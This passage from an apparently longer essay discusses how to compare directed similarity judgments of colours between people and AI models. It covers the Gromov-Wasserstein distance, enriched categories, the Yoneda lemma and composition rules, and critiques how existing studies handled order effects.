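Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, developed the mathematics for comparing directed tables of this kind. They had in mind data such as migration between countries, where the flow in one direction can be much larger than in the other. Their strictest criterion, strong isomorphism, requires a one-to-one matching that preserves the value from each item to every item, including itself. Matched items must also have the same weight, a number expressing how much each item counts.

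Real ratings will almost never meet this criterion exactly, so researchers need a measure of how close two systems come. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance provides one. For a finite number of items, its formula is:

distance(X,Y) = ½ · min over μ of [ Σ |ω_X(x,x′) − ω_Y(y,y′)|^p · μ(x,y) · μ(x′,y′) ]^(1/p)

Here ω_X(x,x′) is the dissimilarity from x to x′ in the first system, and ω_Y(y,y′) is the dissimilarity from y to y′ in the second. The matching, μ, can divide an item's weight among several items in the other system, and μ(x,y) is the share of the total weight that pairs x with y. The power p is at least 1, and setting it to 2 squares the gaps. The calculation has four steps:

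1. Choose a matching.
2. For every two items x and x′, and the items y and y′ matched with them, subtract the dissimilarity from y to y′ from the dissimilarity from x to x′.
3. Raise the size of each gap to the power p, multiply it by the two matching weights, add up the results and take the p-th root.
4. Repeat for every possible matching, and halve the smallest result.

With p = 2 and equal weights, the distance from the person is 0.24 for machine 1 and 0.47 for machine 2. If the researcher averages the two orders first, both distances are zero.

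The formula doesn't require symmetry, because it only subtracts values that run in the same direction. It doesn't require the triangle inequality either, because it never adds the dissimilarities along an indirect path. Chowdhury and Mémoli prove that a best matching always exists, even if the dissimilarities within each system meet neither condition.

They also prove that the distances between whole systems are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. For any pair of items, the gap between the person and machine 2 is the gap between the person and machine 1 plus the gap between machine 1 and machine 2. These gaps are differences between ordinary numbers, so the total mismatch between the person and machine 2 can't exceed the sum of the other two mismatches, whatever the tables contain. In the example, machine 1 is equally far from the person and from machine 2, and the person and machine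 2 are twice that distance apart.

Two structures can be at distance zero without matching one to one. If a machine has two responses with identical directed values, including those between them and from each to itself, the formula treats them as one response with their combined weight. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) uses the same convention for general networks. This convention suits quality spaces fairly well, since Clark also groups stimuli that a subject can't tell apart into one quality.

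To match 93 colors, Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 searches with different settings and starting points and kept the best result. This doesn't guarantee the best possible matching, so a poor match may mean that the search failed. Chowdhury and Mémoli describe lower bounds on the distance that are quicker to calculate and can show that two systems differ without a full search. One of these bounds compares the values going out from each item. The person's values from a are 0, 2 and 6. In machine 2, the values are 0, 4 and 6 from a, 0, 2 and 8 from b, and 0, 6 and 8 from c. None of these lists is the same as the person's list from a, so no matching can preserve every directed value.

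### What the color studies matched

Kawakita and colleagues used the version of the formula with squared gaps, which would have worked on directed ratings. But the matrix for people contained one average for each pair of colors, and the correlations used only one half of each matrix. They averaged five trials for GPT-4. The prompt called one color "Color 1" and the other "Color 2", so position could have influenced the ratings, but the analysis didn't compare the two orders. The 91.4% match between GPT-4 and people with typical vision is therefore not evidence that they share a directional structure. The later comparison between groups of people is not evidence of a shared directional structure either, because it used distances between fitted points.

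Epping and colleagues collected similarity judgments for pairs of nine colors in both orders. A researcher could give a machine the same 81 ordered pairs and compare the remainders. However, few of those pairs showed a reliable order effect, so much of the directional mismatch might be noise.

### Enriched categories

In 2022, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo proposed a different way to represent directed similarity, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between their objects. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows must compose, meaning an arrow from a to b and one from b to c always yield an arrow from a to c. Every object also has an arrow to itself.

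Arrows that are only present or absent are too crude to represent similarity. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, gives the example of drawing an arrow whenever the similarity of two colors is above 0.5. There may then be arrows from green to turquoise and from turquoise to blue, but none from green to blue. The arrows don't compose, so the colors don't form a category.

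An enriched category replaces each arrow with something that can carry more information, such as a number. Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo used the dissimilarity from one color to another. Composition then needs a rule for combining two numbers and comparing the result with a third. If dissimilarities combine by addition, the requirements are:

d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c)

d(a,a) = 0

The composition rule is the triangle inequality. The two conditions don't require d(a,b) to equal d(b,a), so the person in the example, with 2 in one direction and 4 in the other, meets both. Someone with dissimilarities of 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia doesn't meet both, because 9 is more than 2 + 3. Neither does anyone who judges some items to be less similar to themselves than other items are to themselves. The proposal therefore accommodates only one of Tversky's three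 objections, asymmetry.

The triangle inequality for directed dissimilarities is also stricter than the one for averages. Suppose the person's dissimilarity between b and c were 9 in both directions instead of 8. The averages would be 3, 6 and 9, which satisfy the inequality. But the dissimilarity from c to b would be 9, while those from c to a and from a to b would add up to only 6 + 2 = 8. Averaging can therefore hide a violation, although it can never create one.

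These conditions can fail, so whether colors form an enriched category is an empirical question. *Precision phenomenology*, a grant summary from FQxI, which funds research on foundational questions, describes a plan by Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips to test this first. The arbitrary constant is a problem for such a test, as it is for any other test of the triangle inequality.

### What the Yoneda lemma adds

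Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo wanted an enriched category mainly because of the Yoneda lemma. This theorem implies that an object's relations to all the objects in a category, including itself, determine the object up to isomorphism. They take this to mean that we can characterize a color experience by its relations to all the others.

Suppose dissimilarities are additive and every color on the list is exactly as dissimilar to a as it is to b. Since a has zero dissimilarity to itself, it must also have zero dissimilarity to b, and b must have zero dissimilarity to a for the same reason. Conversely, if a and b have zero dissimilarity in both directions, the triangle inequality implies that every other color must be equally dissimilar to both.

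This result shows only that a color's place in the table identifies it within that table. It does not establish Lyre's claim that the color's relations are all there is to the experience. If two experiences felt different but had zero dissimilarity in both directions, they would be indistinguishable in the category.

The lemma doesn't match a person's experiences with a machine's either. If red, green and blue are all 5 apart, red's list of dissimilarities to the three colors is 0, 5, 5 and blue's is 5, 5, 0. The lists differ only because we know which entry belongs to which color, so we can't use them to tell red from blue once the labels are hidden.

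Le objects that the lemma doesn't apply to every relation. A yes-or-no relation has to be reflexive, so that every item has it to itself, and transitive, so that if A has it to B and B has it to C, then A has it to C. "Similar to" isn't transitive, because green is similar to turquoise and turquoise is similar to blue, but green isn't similar to blue.

### Changing the composition rule

Dissimilarities can combine by rules other than addition. Le lists several rules, known as t-norms, for combining numbers between 0 and 1. When applied to similarities, each rule uses a's similarity to b and b's similarity to c to set a minimum for a's similarity to c. The table shows this minimum when the first two similarities are both 0.7.

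| Rule | How it combines two similarities | Minimum for a to c |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | takes the smaller | 0.70 |
| Product | multiplies them | 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | adds them and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0 | 0.40 |
| Drastic | gives 0 unless one of them is 1 | 0.00 |

A similarity of 0.3 from a to c breaks the first three rules but not the last. The product rule is the multiplicative triangle inequality, so choosing a composition rule raises the same problem as choosing a linking function. The drastic rule permits nearly any violation, so under that rule we learn almost nothing about the colors by calling them an enriched category.

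Another option is to repair the data. Le describes a standard way to turn any table of directed values into a category by treating every path between two items as an arrow. When values combine by addition, this replaces each dissimilarity with the length of the shortest path, as Fechnerian scaling does before it combines the two directions. The dissimilarity of 9 between Jamaica and Russia would fall to 5, the length of the path through Cuba. A dissimilarity of 20 would also fall to 5, so two people whose ratings differed greatly could get the same category.

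Le's last suggestion is to drop composition and use enriched quivers, which record items and the directed values between them without requiring the values to combine. An enriched quiver of dissimilarities is the same kind of table that Chowdhury and Mémoli compare, but without the weights. When tables satisfy the triangle inequality, the enriched categories they define are isomorphic if a one-to-one matching preserves every directed value. The two approaches therefore agree wherever both apply, but the Gromov-Wasserstein distance also applies to tables that violate the triangle inequality.

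### Can arrows accommodate triangle violations?

In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that the directed arrows of a category can accommodate violations of both symmetry and the triangle inequality. Whether this works depends on what the arrows mean and how they compose.

In one of their examples, an arrow means "is nearly indistinguishable from". Such arrows don't reliably compose, because a series of nearly indistinguishable shades can lead from green to blue. In another, arrows order colors by how similar they are to a reference color. These arrows do compose, as long as people's choices aren't circular. But an order has no lengths to add, so the triangle inequality doesn't apply to it, and it can't represent violations of that inequality.

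A researcher could also label arrows with ratings. The arrows from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia would compose into an arrow from Jamaica to Russia, alongside the direct arrow with its rating of 9. A category can have several arrows between the same two objects, but the composite arrow would not limit the direct arrow's rating, so the category would contain no more information about similarity than the original table.

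The category that Lee-Youngzie and colleagues define for dissimilarity data works differently. Its objects are whole dissimilarity matrices rather than single experiences. An arrow from one matrix to another is a function, m, that assigns each item in the first an item in the second without making any pair less dissimilar:

d_X(x,x′) ≤ d_Y(m(x),m(x′))

Two arrows are composed by applying one function after the other. If no dissimilarity shrinks at either step, none shrinks overall. This doesn't depend on the triangle inequality, so the matrices can violate it. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues acknowledge order effects, but for simplicity their definition assumes that every matrix is symmetric, which composition doesn't require. The additive enriched category, by contrast, allows asymmetry but requires the triangle inequality.

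They use these arrows to relate the experience of a whole scene to that of one part of it. In their example, people see one striped pattern on the left and another on the right. The rule implies that two displays should seem at least as different when people attend only to the left side as when they attend to both sides. This is plausible if the displays differ on the left, but if they differ only on the right, people attending to the left should find them almost identical, which breaks the rule. The definition therefore needs a restriction, whether or not the metric axioms hold.

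An arrow of this kind wouldn't be enough to match a person with a machine, because there would be an arrow from anyone's matrix to that of a machine that gave every pair of different items the maximum dissimilarity. A match would need a one-to-one function that shrinks no dissimilarity and whose inverse shrinks none either, so each dissimilarity must equal its counterpart. If the researcher also dropped the assumption of symmetry, this test would be the same as matching every directed value.

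### What else the directional part preserves

Keeping ratings for both orders of comparison also keeps any errors that depend on order. If one person's ratings are asymmetric because of memory and another's because of the wording of the question, a match between their asymmetries doesn't show that their experiences have the same structure. A mismatch could also wrongly suggest that their experiences differ in structure.

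Noise is a bigger problem for the remainder than for the symmetric part. If the ratings in each order have a standard error of 0.2 points, both parts have a standard error of about 0.14. On a scale from 0 to 7, that error is small compared with the differences between distances, which can be several points, but it is larger than the remainder of about 0.1 produced by an asymmetry of 3% of the scale.

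A researcher can check whether keeping direction is worthwhile by testing whether directed or averaged ratings from one session better predict the same person's ratings in another. Averaging the two orders halves the variance due to noise but adds an error equal to half the true difference between them. If the asymmetry is 3% of the scale and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, directed ratings predict better only after about 45 ratings in each order. Epping and colleagues collected four per person. Pooling their 40 participants gives 160, which would be enough if people's asymmetries were similar, but not if they varied widely or canceled out.

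The researcher also needs to know how much directional mismatch would arise by chance. They can estimate this by randomly swapping the two orders within each person's ratings of each pair and repeating the comparison many times. This keeps the noise but removes any consistent direction. Two systems share a directional structure only if their remainders agree better than the shuffled versions do.

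### When to keep the direction

Even a reliable remainder may come only from biases toward single items. If so, the remainder from a to b is a's score minus b's score. Nine colors give 36 remainders, but eight numbers determine all the differences between scores. The researcher can find the scores that fit best and examine what they don't explain.

If scores account for the whole remainder, comparing the scores separately is clearer than combining them with the distances. A person and a machine might have the same distances between colors but differ in which colors they treat as most prominent.

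Asymmetries that form a circle would be a better reason to use directed matching, because biases toward single items can't produce them. To be convincing, the circle would have to appear in repeated judgments by the same people and in colors that the researcher hadn't used to discover it. It should also persist when the question changes and when the colors swap positions on the screen. Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that a pattern of asymmetries across many colors is harder to explain than an asymmetry in a single pair, and a circular pattern could distinguish between the explanations.

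The machine would need the same tests, including repeated trials with the items in both positions in the prompt. To make a large study feasible, Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest dividing the pairs among many online participants, but each person would then judge only a fraction of them. Testing fewer colors, with many judgments from each person, would better show whether individuals have a directional structure.
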